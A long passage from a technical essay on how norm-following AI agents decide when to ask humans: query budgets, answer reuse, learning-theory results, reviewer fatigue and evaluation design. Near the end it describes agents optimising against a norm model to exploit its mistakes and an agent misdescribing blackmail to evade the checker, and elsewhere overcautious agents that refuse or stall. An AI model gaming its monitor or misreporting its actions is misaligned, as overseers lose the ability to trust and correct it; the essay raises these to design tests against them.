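Wang and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary thresholds on a single score, tuned to act on the same share of cases. The accuracy of the actions differed by at most 1.6 percentage points in either direction. They accept that tuned thresholds can match their method, but say its advantage is that it turns a declared budget into a rule before deployment, without a search for each task. However, they chose the budgets by searching each task's training data, so the experiments don't really demonstrate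 that advantage.

All six benchmarks use questions with correct answers, and the two-number summary looks risky for norms. If the models confidently agree that eating with the left hand in Delhi is fine, their debate looks just like one about an easy arithmetic problem, and the program will rate it as equally reliable. A designer with a few hundred labelled actions would do better to use a single threshold with an upper bound on its error rate, as Jung and colleagues do, and to require approval for any action whose expected harm outweighs the burden of asking a human even when p is small.

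## Setting a query budget for a whole run

An agent that makes thousands of decisions can easily have more questions worth asking than people have time to answer. The designer then has to set a query budget, which limits how many questions the agent may ask in a day or over a whole run. An agent following the rule for a single decision ignores this budget. It asks whenever the answer is worth more than the burden q on the person who gives it, even if saving the question for later would be more useful.

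### A price for each question

Without an answer, the agent's expected loss is the smaller of p · V for acting and (1 − p) · R for refusing, where V is still the harm of a wrong action and R is the loss from a needless refusal. A correct answer removes this expected loss, so the size of the loss is a good measure of the question's value.

Suppose the agent has one question left and two decisions to make. The first is which fork to use, with p = 0.5 and V = R = 1, so a question saves 0.5. The second is whether to take an action with p = 0.05, V = 100 and R = 10. Acting has an expected loss of 5 and refusing 9.5, so a question saves 5. The agent should therefore ask about the second decision, although it is much less uncertain about that one.

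The same comparison works for any number of decisions. If the agent asks a question that saves 3 and skips one that would have saved 5, swapping them would be an improvement. The best use of a budget is therefore to ask the most valuable questions until it runs out, which amounts to a single cut-off for the whole run:

ask if min(p · V, (1 − p) · R) > q + λ

Here λ is the value the agent gives up by using one question from the budget. If the budget covers every question worth asking, λ is 0. With V = 100, R = 10 and q = 2, raising λ from 0 to 3 narrows the range in which the agent asks from 0.02–0.80 to 0.05–0.50.

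To set λ, the designer can log p, V and R for a few weeks of decisions and work out what each question would have saved. Suppose a typical day has 1,000 decisions, of which 800 involve no real doubt. The other 200 look like this:

| Decisions | p | V | R | Saved by a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.03 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

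With q = 2, asking is worthwhile in 100 cases. If the budget is 40 questions, any λ between 1 and 3 selects the right ones. They save 240 and impose a burden of 80, for a net gain of 160. An agent with λ = 0 would ask about the first 40 cases it met that were worth more than 2, for an average net gain of 88. An agent that asks wherever entropy is highest would use all 40 questions on forks, saving 20 and imposing a burden of 80, for a net loss of 60.

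The log also shows whether a bigger budget would be worthwhile. Each question from the 41st to the hundredth would save 3 and impose a burden of 2, for a net gain of only 1.

Some days are busier than others, so λ, the penalty for each question, has to change during the run. The designer can raise λ whenever the agent asks more questions than planned and lower it whenever the agent asks fewer. For example, if each question above the plan adds 0.25, and the agent asks nine questions in an hour instead of five, λ rises from 2 to 3. The designer can also recompute λ from the log, using the number of questions and decisions that remain. λ should usually fall near the end of the day, because unused questions are lost unless the designer lets the agent carry them over.

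A high threshold for asking can be dangerous. When a case falls below it, the agent acts if acting has a lower expected loss than refusing. An agent that uses many questions in the morning could therefore take risks in the afternoon that it would otherwise have asked about. The designer should reserve some questions for actions that could do serious harm, and have the agent refuse those actions if the reserve runs out.

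The estimated value of a question also depends on p, which comes from the norm model. If the model wrongly classifies eating with the left hand in Delhi as fine, with high confidence, asking about it looks worthless, so the agent never asks and never discovers the mistake. It therefore makes sense to ask a few questions about randomly chosen actions as well. Five a day for 60 days gives 300 answers, and if none of them reveals a mistake, the designer can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 1% of such actions.

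### Reusing the answers

If the robot sets the table every evening for a month and the host's preference doesn't change, one answer about the fork saves 15, not just the 0.5 that made the question look like a waste. An agent that can remember answers should add these later savings to the value of a question, so it will ask more at first and less as it collects answers.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten locations at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each location, Pepper filmed the room, guessed what kind of room it was, and asked the experimenter to confirm or correct the guess. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether an action was permissible there. It chose the actions at random from a set of six, including talking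 loudly, talking quietly, listening and walking. Ayub and Wagner set the limit of three arbitrarily, to avoid annoying people.

Pepper stored the answers as belief intervals from Dempster–Shafer theory. The lower end of an interval is the evidence for a claim, and the upper end is 1 minus the evidence against it (Olson and Forbus, 2022, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*). So [1, 1] means true, [0, 0] false and [0, 1] complete ignorance. These intervals let an agent distinguish an action nobody has mentioned from one that people have given conflicting answers about.

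The robot recognized as new four of the five rooms from new categories, and named the correct category for four of the other five. Three questions took about ten seconds. By the end, the robot had intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of room and action. Ayub and Wagner left choosing actions from the stored norms for future work, so the experiment shows that a robot can collect permissions by asking, but not that it behaves better afterwards.

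Pepper could ask three questions per location, and so at most six per kind of room, and the published intervals account for all six in every case. We can therefore work out that it asked about 18 combinations once and six combinations twice. All six repeated questions got a different answer the second time. For example, the experimenter, who based the answers on earlier studies of norms, said that talking quietly was not permissible in one library but was permissible in the other. Six pairs are very few, but they are a warning against recording a single answer as certain, as Pepper did with each first answer.

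Certainty after one answer also causes a mathematical problem. Dempster's rule divides by 1 minus the conflict between the two sources it combines, so it divides by zero if one source is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no". Pepper's intervals avoided this but depended on the order of the answers. A "no" followed by a "yes" gave [0, 0.5], which counts as evidence against, and a "yes" followed by a "no" presumably gave [0.5, 1], which counts as evidence in favor.

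It would be better to treat each answer as not fully reliable. If the designer gives every answer a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, one "yes" produces the interval [0.80, 1] and two independent ones produce [0.96, 1]. A "yes" and a "no" produce [0.44, 0.56] in either order, which correctly describes a conflict.

### When an answer doesn't carry over

If the owner of a lantern says the agent may take it, the agent has permission to take that lantern but not her neighbor's, and perhaps not hers during a power cut. The agent should therefore store each answer with its circumstances, including who gave it, where, and what was at stake.

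Permission also depends on who has the right to give it. If one passenger says she doesn't mind the seat in front of her reclining, the agent learns very little about whether the passenger behind another seat would mind. Reusing her answer for everyone would treat a question on which people disagree as settled.

Olson and Forbus add that the agent should record what people do separately from what they approve of. Cheating is common, but few people would call it permissible. If the agent asks whether guests take food from the fridge and hears that they do it all the time, it may still need to ask whether the host minds.

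A mistake about the setting can also make a correct answer harmful. Pepper learned that talking loudly is allowed in kitchens and forbidden in libraries, but it misjudged one room in five. If it mistook a library for a kitchen, it would confidently conclude that talking loudly was allowed. A sensible policy is to reuse an answer only in the same place at first, and extend it to similar places once several answers agree. When a mistake would do serious harm, the agent should ask again even if the old answer seems to fit.

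### Asking when far from known cases

How similar must two cases be before the agent can reuse an answer? Learning theorists have stated this question precisely in work on agents that must avoid irreparable mistakes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions in a row. At each step the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own.

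The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step, which makes the problem much harder than ordinary learning. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at every step has a low average risk, but over 10,000 steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 20,000. So the total risk, not just the average risk per step, has to shrink as the run gets longer.

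In general this is impossible without constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues prove it by dividing the possible cases into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and around 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess may add a risk of only about 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to below 1 in 10,000.

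Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's decisions must follow some rule from a known family that isn't too complicated to learn. (Technically, the family needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the cases are also not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of verdicts the family can fit.) The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar cases, which the paper calls local generalization. If x is the current case, x′ an earlier one, π(x) the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) the probability that action a avoids catastrophe, then

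|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the risk of using the answer from x′ instead of asking about x. It is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of possible rules. It occasionally asks the mentor a question at random and reduces the weight of rules that conflict with the answers. At every step, a rule from the list proposes an action. Among the cases the agent asked about because they were unfamiliar, it then looks for the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action. If this case is close enough, the agent acts, and otherwise it asks. For example, if the rule proposes taking the lantern, a case in which the owner said no doesn't count, however close it is.

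The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm of each mistake. If the agent makes 100 mistakes and each adds a risk of at most 0.01%, the total added risk is at most 1%. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret goes to zero as T grows, roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 1), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a case. The share of steps with a question also goes to zero.

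*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. In its motivating example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can learn which is which by trying them, but it can ask a mentor. The paper proves that if an algorithm guarantees low catastrophe regret in general, the reward it loses over T steps, compared with the mentor, is at most T + 1 times the bound on that regret. If the bound over 10,000 steps is 0.001, the agent loses at most about ten steps' worth of reward.

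In this version, the number of questions and the lost reward both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). This is less than T, so the agent does become self-sufficient eventually. But if we set every other factor in the bound to 1, a run of a million steps gives these results:

| Dimensions (n) | Steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,024 | 99% |

RoBERTa-large, the language model in the Jiminy Cricket agent, represents its input in 1,024 dimensions. Even with ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. This figure comes from an upper bound, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but this isn't guaranteed. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than asking at every step when the number of dimensions is large. They expect that starting with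 a set of answered cases would help considerably, and a norm model's training data could serve as one.

A norm model would also have to measure similarity in a way that matches moral importance. It would have to place "killing a bear to save a child" far from "killing a bear to please a child", even though the wording is nearly the same. Otherwise, local generalization would hold only with a huge L. The algorithm also relies on computing these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

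The proofs assume one mentor with a fixed rule, so they don't apply directly if the agent asks several people who disagree, or one person who changes their mind. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so the mentor also has to be safe. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost always safe mentor exists for it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

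*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an approach that doesn't use distances. An idealized agent considers many possible models of the world and assigns each one a probability, which it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, then picks the plan whose worst-case value across those models is highest. This is like taking the worst case over an ensemble, except that β determines which members count.

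Suppose three models have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | Model 1 (0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plan A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value of plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses A, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it has to include the third, so A's worst case falls to 0.1 and the agent chooses B.

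To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do, and asks the mentor if this estimate exceeds its pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's estimated value is 0.7, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.6 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks 5% of the time. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

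Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Unlike Plaut and colleagues, they don't give a rate, so a designer can't use the result to estimate how many questions a run of a given length needs.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a chosen class, the designer can set β high enough that, with high probability, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time. The event doesn't have to be described in advance, which is useful for norms because nobody can list every way an agent might offend people. But the result doesn't protect against repetition. If the mentor has ever taken a lantern without permission, the guarantee no longer stops the agent from doing the same.

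The proofs require the agent's candidate models to include the true model of the world and the true model of the mentor. If all the norm models in an ensemble share a mistake, the ensemble doesn't meet this requirement, and no value of β helps. Including every computable model would meet it, but no real computer could work with such a set.

Like a pessimistic ensemble, this agent can become too cautious to act. A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, explains that more training data reduces this problem by ruling out models that predict disaster from actions people have taken safely. For a norm agent, that would mean collecting many examples of ordinary acceptable behavior.

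In both theories, the mentor chooses the action. Most deployed systems use a weaker safeguard, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor asked to step in may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even if that mentor would never carry it out by accident.

### How much people can review

Delays grow quickly as reviewers approach the limit of how many questions they can answer. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per question on average, or 30 questions an hour. If questions arrive at random at a rate of 15 an hour, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four minutes for an answer. At 27 an hour, the average wait is 20 minutes.

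With the earlier penalty of 0.5 per minute of delay, asking a question at the busier rate adds a total loss of 12. A question can prevent a loss of at most 9.1 when V = 100 and R = 10, so an agent that sends 27 questions an hour would be better off not asking at all. The budget should therefore stay well below the reviewer's theoretical capacity, and λ should rise when the queue gets longer.

The best measurements of how often deployed agents ask a human come from companies that make coding agents. These measurements concern software commands, not moral norms, and the companies collected most of the figures themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code by default asked for approval before every shell command and file change, so users couldn't start a long task and walk away.

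Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this suggests that experienced users were still watching, but stepped in when something went wrong instead of approving every step.

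Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action, the closest equivalent to a question about a norm. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and that Claude itself made these classifications.

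The same report estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked a human only before irreversible actions would make about 8 queries per 1,000 actions, which even a small budget could cover. But it would not ask before reversible actions that people still object to, like reading someone's diary and putting it back.

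Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. A classifier checks the agent's actions, and when it blocks one, it sends back an explanation so that the agent can try something narrower before a person has to get involved. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, they don't show how much interruptions fell. A norm agent could also look for a safer alternative first, which is a good way to ask people fewer questions.

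### When approval becomes a habit

People who see many requests may approve them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The company's experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, caught 89%.

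Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for more independent confirmation. He agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but notes that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have paid less attention than people would at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

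If reviewers of moral questions were this inattentive, asking them would be nearly useless. For the action with p = 0.05 and V = 100, suppose the reviewer catches 13.6% of wrong actions and never refuses an acceptable one. Acting without asking has an expected loss of 5, while asking has an expected loss of 2 + 0.864 · 5, or about 6.3. With V = 100, R = 10 and q = 2, the agent should not consult such a reviewer at any value of p.

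Reviewers also seem to pay less attention as the questions add up. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), a secondary account of the experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, if an action has an expected harm of 5, an early question would reduce that harm by 0.85 and a late one by 0.25. Trivial questions therefore make later, important ones less valuable, which is a reason to set λ above zero even when the reviewer has time to spare.

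Hyrax also reports that people rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex when a question gives them something to decide. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than single commands, because plans probably need correcting more often. A norm agent could ask once about a plan to enter a neighbor's house and borrow a lantern, instead of asking separately about the gate, the door and the lantern.

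## Testing whether the uncertainty handling helps

Ensembles, thresholds and questions all take money or people's time, so a designer needs evidence that they prevent violations a simpler agent would have committed. A test should follow this order:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, the error budget, the query budget and the simpler agents to compare with.
2. Collect decisions the agent really faced, have people label the candidate actions, and keep the cases for setting thresholds apart from the cases for testing.
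3. Plot the violation rate against the share of decisions on which the agent acts without asking.
4. Put the simpler agents through the same decisions.
5. Let every version act, and count completed tasks, refusals and questions.
6. Run the stress tests, and keep reading the logs after deployment.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

The plot in step 3 is a risk-coverage curve, which researchers use for classifiers that can decline to answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier accepts and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. For a norm agent, coverage is the share of decisions where it acts without asking, and selective risk is the violation rate among those actions. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve.

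Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions and would commit 60 violations if it always acted. As the designer makes the cut-off stricter, the results might look like this:

| Decisions on which the agent acts alone | Violations | Violation rate | Rate if it asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 6% |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 6% |

A designer who accepts an error rate of up to 3% finds that level on the curve and reads off a coverage of 80%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, calls this number the coverage at a target risk. It also checks on separate data that the risk stays below the target. A norm classifier needs the same check.

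Asking about actions chosen at random gives a flat line, because it removes right and wrong actions in equal proportion. With a perfect ranking, the first 60 questions would be about the 60 wrong actions, so the curve would reach zero at 94% coverage.

The curve in the example stops falling below 50% coverage. The agent asks 300 more questions and prevents only three more violations, because the last two are among the cases it is surest about. No cut-off removes such confident errors at a reasonable price. (Two violations in 200 actions is thin evidence, though. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.)

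Many papers reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends the area because, unlike older measures such as AUROC, it accounts for how many cases go to a human. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that selective risk isn't suitable for averaging over all cut-offs. It adds that a popular correction, subtracting the best possible area, still mixes the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the accuracy of the classifier. The objection seems right for a norm agent. If people can answer questions about 20% of its decisions, its operator needs to know the risk at 80% coverage, and a system with a smaller area can still have a higher risk there.

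### What the curve leaves out

An agent that refuses every action commits no violations. An agent that refuses only doubtful actions, instead of asking about them, can also improve its curve, since refusing and asking both lower the coverage. The designer should therefore report task completion, refusals and questions next to the curve, and have people label a sample of the refused actions to see how many were acceptable. The designer should also report a separate count of violations that a human approved, because these cause harm too.

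Results from the MACHIAVELLI games show that a violation count can be misleading without the points the agent earned. Mujtaba and colleagues tested a language-model agent whose prompt included an instruction to behave ethically. On their scale, where random play scores 100, its total violations came to 97, compared with 162 for the agent trained to earn points. But the prompted agent earned only 12.4 points, while random play earned 12.0. It committed fewer violations than the trained agent mostly because it made little progress in the games.

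### Four comparisons

| Compare with | What a better result rules out |
|---|---|
| The same norm model with one well-tuned cut-off | The agent improved only by being stricter |
| One model with the same total computation | The ensemble helped only because it was bigger |
| Random questions at the same budget | Human answers helped, and the choice of questions didn't matter |
| A perfect judge | Nothing; it shows how much improvement is possible |

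The single cut-off must let the agent act on the same share of decisions as the full system. Otherwise, the comparison only measures which one is stricter. A single cut-off is hard to beat, since tuned thresholds did about as well as Wang and colleagues' bounds for individual cases.

A test should compare a five-member ensemble with a single model that is about five times as large or takes five times as long on each case. The reward models of Zhang, Ton and colleagues show that the single model can perform better.

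The comparison with random questions takes little effort and is easy to forget. Suppose the agent in the table asks about 200 decisions at random and a person corrects every mistake. Violations fall from 60 to 48, so researchers could truthfully report a 20% reduction even though the uncertainty estimates contributed nothing.

The perfect judge uses the reference labels as its verdicts, as in Jiminy Cricket, and shows what better judgments could achieve with everything else unchanged. In MACHIAVELLI, the perfect judge lowered the deception score from 142 to 34. The classifiers alone lowered it to 65, achieving about 71% of that reduction. The agent earned barely more points with the perfect judge than with the classifiers, which suggests that better classifiers would do little for its progress. To improve progress, the designer would have to change the steering rule.

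### How much data a test needs

Violations are rare in a good agent, so comparing two good agents takes a lot of data. If the true violation rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of autonomous actions that each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

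| Violation rates | Autonomous actions per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

If an agent's true violation rate is 1%, it still has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent actions without a violation. So zero violations in 300 actions only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions without a violation.

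The formula assumes that actions are independent, but actions in the same episode usually aren't. An agent that wrongly believes it owns a house may commit ten violations there because of that one mistake. If an episode has 100 actions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of actions grows by a factor of 1 + 99 · 0.05, or about six. Each version then needs about 13,700 actions instead of 2,300, which is 137 episodes.

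Labeling mistakes also matter at these rates. If the people checking the agent wrongly mark 1% of acceptable actions as violations, true violation rates of 2% and 1% are measured as about 3% and 2%, and the test needs about 3,900 actions per version instead of 2,300. Having a second person check every apparent violation takes little extra work, since there are few of them.

Testing both versions on the same recorded decisions saves a lot of labelling. Only decisions where exactly one version commits a violation help measure the difference between them. If the better version avoids half of the other's violations and adds none of its own, about 800 shared decisions are enough to distinguish a 2% violation rate from a 1% rate. This pairing only works with recorded decisions, because agents that act freely soon face different situations.

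### Small edits that reverse the verdict

Ordinary test cases resemble the training data, so a norm model can do well on them without detecting what makes an action wrong. A contrast set tests for this using existing cases with small edits. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) presents one for Moral Stories, a dataset of short stories in which someone follows or breaks a social norm. The dataset's creators had trained a classifier to 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald's copy, based on RoBERTa, reached 99.6% on the original test stories.

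| Edit | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Names or genders swapped | 324 | 100% |
| Misleading or irrelevant norm attached | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that implies the wrong verdict | 328 | 71.7% |
| Changed facts that reverse the verdict | 188 | 51.6% |
| Changed facts, object only | 23 | 26.1% |

In one edit, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. Some edits that reverse the verdict change only three to five words.

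The classifier labelled nearly all the original stories correctly, so if it had ignored every edit, it would have been wrong about almost all the edited ones. Its 51.6% accuracy on the edited stories therefore means that it detected about half of the reversals, not that it was guessing. It detected about a quarter of the reversals that changed only an object, but there were just 23 of these, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 48%. One person wrote all the edits and decided the new labels, and other people might not have accepted every reversal.

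A later experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), gave both versions of each case to people as well as models. It used 30 scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each, such as changing "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "to shave him". In the human study, 374 Americans rated the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. The human average crossed zero in eight scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's did not cross zero in any.

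These models are old now, but GPT-4o-mini's failure is still relevant to test design. It ordered 24 of the 30 pairs as people did, but the two scores in most pairs barely differed. It scored shaming the elder at −3.90 and shaving him at −3.82. That order is correct, but an agent with a cut-off would refuse to shave him. A contrast set for a norm agent should therefore check which side of the cut-off each version falls on.

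Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, offer a good model for making such a set. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had five annotators rate them. They fixed their rules before collecting ratings, and kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and the annotators recognised the kind of standard involved. Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed.

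### Edits that should change nothing

An agent should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and is instructed to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation at five levels of severity. They also wrote versions with an extra fact that settles the case, such as a manager's permission to intervene. They ran every ambiguous version 100 times and every settled version 20 times, for 3,500 runs per model and job.

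Paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. That is the worst case among many, but with 100 runs per version, chance can't explain it. None of the nine models behaved coherently in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another.

This design would suit a norm agent well if the designer also recorded the agent's questions. The agent should ask at about the same rate for every paraphrase, and it should stop asking once the extra fact settles the matter. If it asks just as often about the settled versions, the ambiguity isn't prompting its questions.

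Newer models still show this instability. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4, reworded a sample of moral dilemmas twice. A model's most common rating stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50–75% of dilemmas, although its ranking of the dilemmas barely changed. Here too, the ranking is more reliable than the ratings, so cases near a cut-off can easily be misclassified.

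The designer should count flips in each direction, since a flip toward "acceptable" can let a violation through. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), nine models judged 27 variants of the same sentences, and most changed "unfair" to "fair" more often than the reverse. Fitzgerald's classifier passed all its name and gender swap tests, so not every model has this weakness.

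When van Nuenen moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), 22.5% of verdicts changed. A designer should therefore test the norm model with exactly the prompt the agent will use.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A norm model that makes more mistakes on edited cases can still be safe if its uncertainty also rises on those cases, because the agent will then ask a human. Fitzgerald measured only accuracy, so his results don't show whether this happens. The designer can check by comparing how often the agent asks on the original and edited cases. If accuracy falls from 99% to 52% but the agent goes from asking in 5% of cases to only 8%, the uncertainty estimate has failed.

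The available evidence is mixed. Van Nuenen asked models for the same verdict repeatedly and found that those with varied answers were more likely to flip after an edit. The correlation ran from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. But even where the answers hardly varied, the predicted chance of a flip was 15–25%, so consistent answers are a weak guarantee. (A flip shows instability, which isn't the same as a mistake.)

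The tone of the explanations doesn't help identify unstable verdicts. Van Nuenen's most disruptive edit to the stories was retelling them in the third person. It flipped 27.3% of verdicts, yet the explanations became slightly more confident. The increase was about one confident word in 1,200, too small to mean much by itself, but there was no drop in confidence to warn of the flips.

In the experiment with reworded scenarios, GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave consistent answers that were far from people's ratings. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 on average. The model rated it 3.81, and its ten answers had a standard deviation of only 0.07. An agent that asked a human only when the model's repeated answers differed would not have asked about this scenario. It would also have missed the disagreement among people, whose ratings had a standard deviation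 of 2.93.

### New settings, other communities and an agent that searches

To test how the agent handles an unfamiliar setting, the designer leaves a whole category out of training and calibration, such as every case set in a library, and then tests the agent on that category. Removing random cases isn't enough, because similar ones remain. Some loss of accuracy is normal, and the agent should respond by asking a human more often. A calibrated guarantee can fail here, as Sundarsingh and colleagues' guarantee did on new kinds of task.

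Labels for another community's norms have to come from people who live in that community. If American crowdworkers label the cases about dinner in Delhi, their labels will repeat the norm model's mistake, and the test will count it as correct. The designer should plot a separate curve for each community, because a good average can hide a small group that the system nearly always gets wrong. Agreement within the ensemble doesn't rule this out, since its members can all make the same mistake.

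The hardest test lets the agent optimise against the norm score. The designer can let it choose the most rewarding permitted action from 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 candidates, and have people check its choices for violations. If violations rise with the number of candidates while the norm scores stay low, the agent is finding the norm model's mistakes. The designer should repeat the test after the agent has trained with the penalty, because it may have learned which violations the norm model misses.

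An agent that describes its own actions can get around the norm model even more easily. Fitzgerald imagines one that reports blackmailing a politician as helping him to reconsider his policies. This might work well, since accuracy fell to 77.1% when he edited stories to state the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and to 59.4% when the wording only implied it. A separate program should therefore write the descriptions, and the contrast set should include some euphemisms.

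### Signs of failure in the logs

After deployment, the agent will meet cases that no test included. The log for every decision should contain the description, each ensemble member's score, the cut-off, what the agent did, and who answered any question it asked.

Confident errors are violations that score far below the cut-off with little spread between the ensemble members. Nobody reviews actions the agent was sure about, so people have to label a random sample of autonomous actions to find these errors. If most of the violations in the sample score just under a cut-off of 0.12, a slightly lower cut-off will catch them. If they score 0.03, the norm model needs new training data, because a cut-off that low would stop the agent from doing almost anything.

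If people approve 196 of the 200 actions the agent asks about, and most of those involve forks, the agent is using its query budget on harmless cases. This usually happens because the trigger depends on entropy or unfamiliarity but not on the stakes. But reviewers who approve out of habit would produce the same record. To tell the two apart, the designer can add a few clearly wrong actions to the queue, make sure the agent can't carry them out, and see whether reviewers reject them.

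If refusals climb from 5% to 15% of decisions while the tasks stay the same, labelling 50 of the refused actions will usually show why. If 45 were acceptable, something in the new cases is raising the norm model's uncertainty, or the pessimistic score weights that uncertainty too heavily. If most were unacceptable, the refusals were mostly correct, and the part of the agent that proposes actions has got worse.

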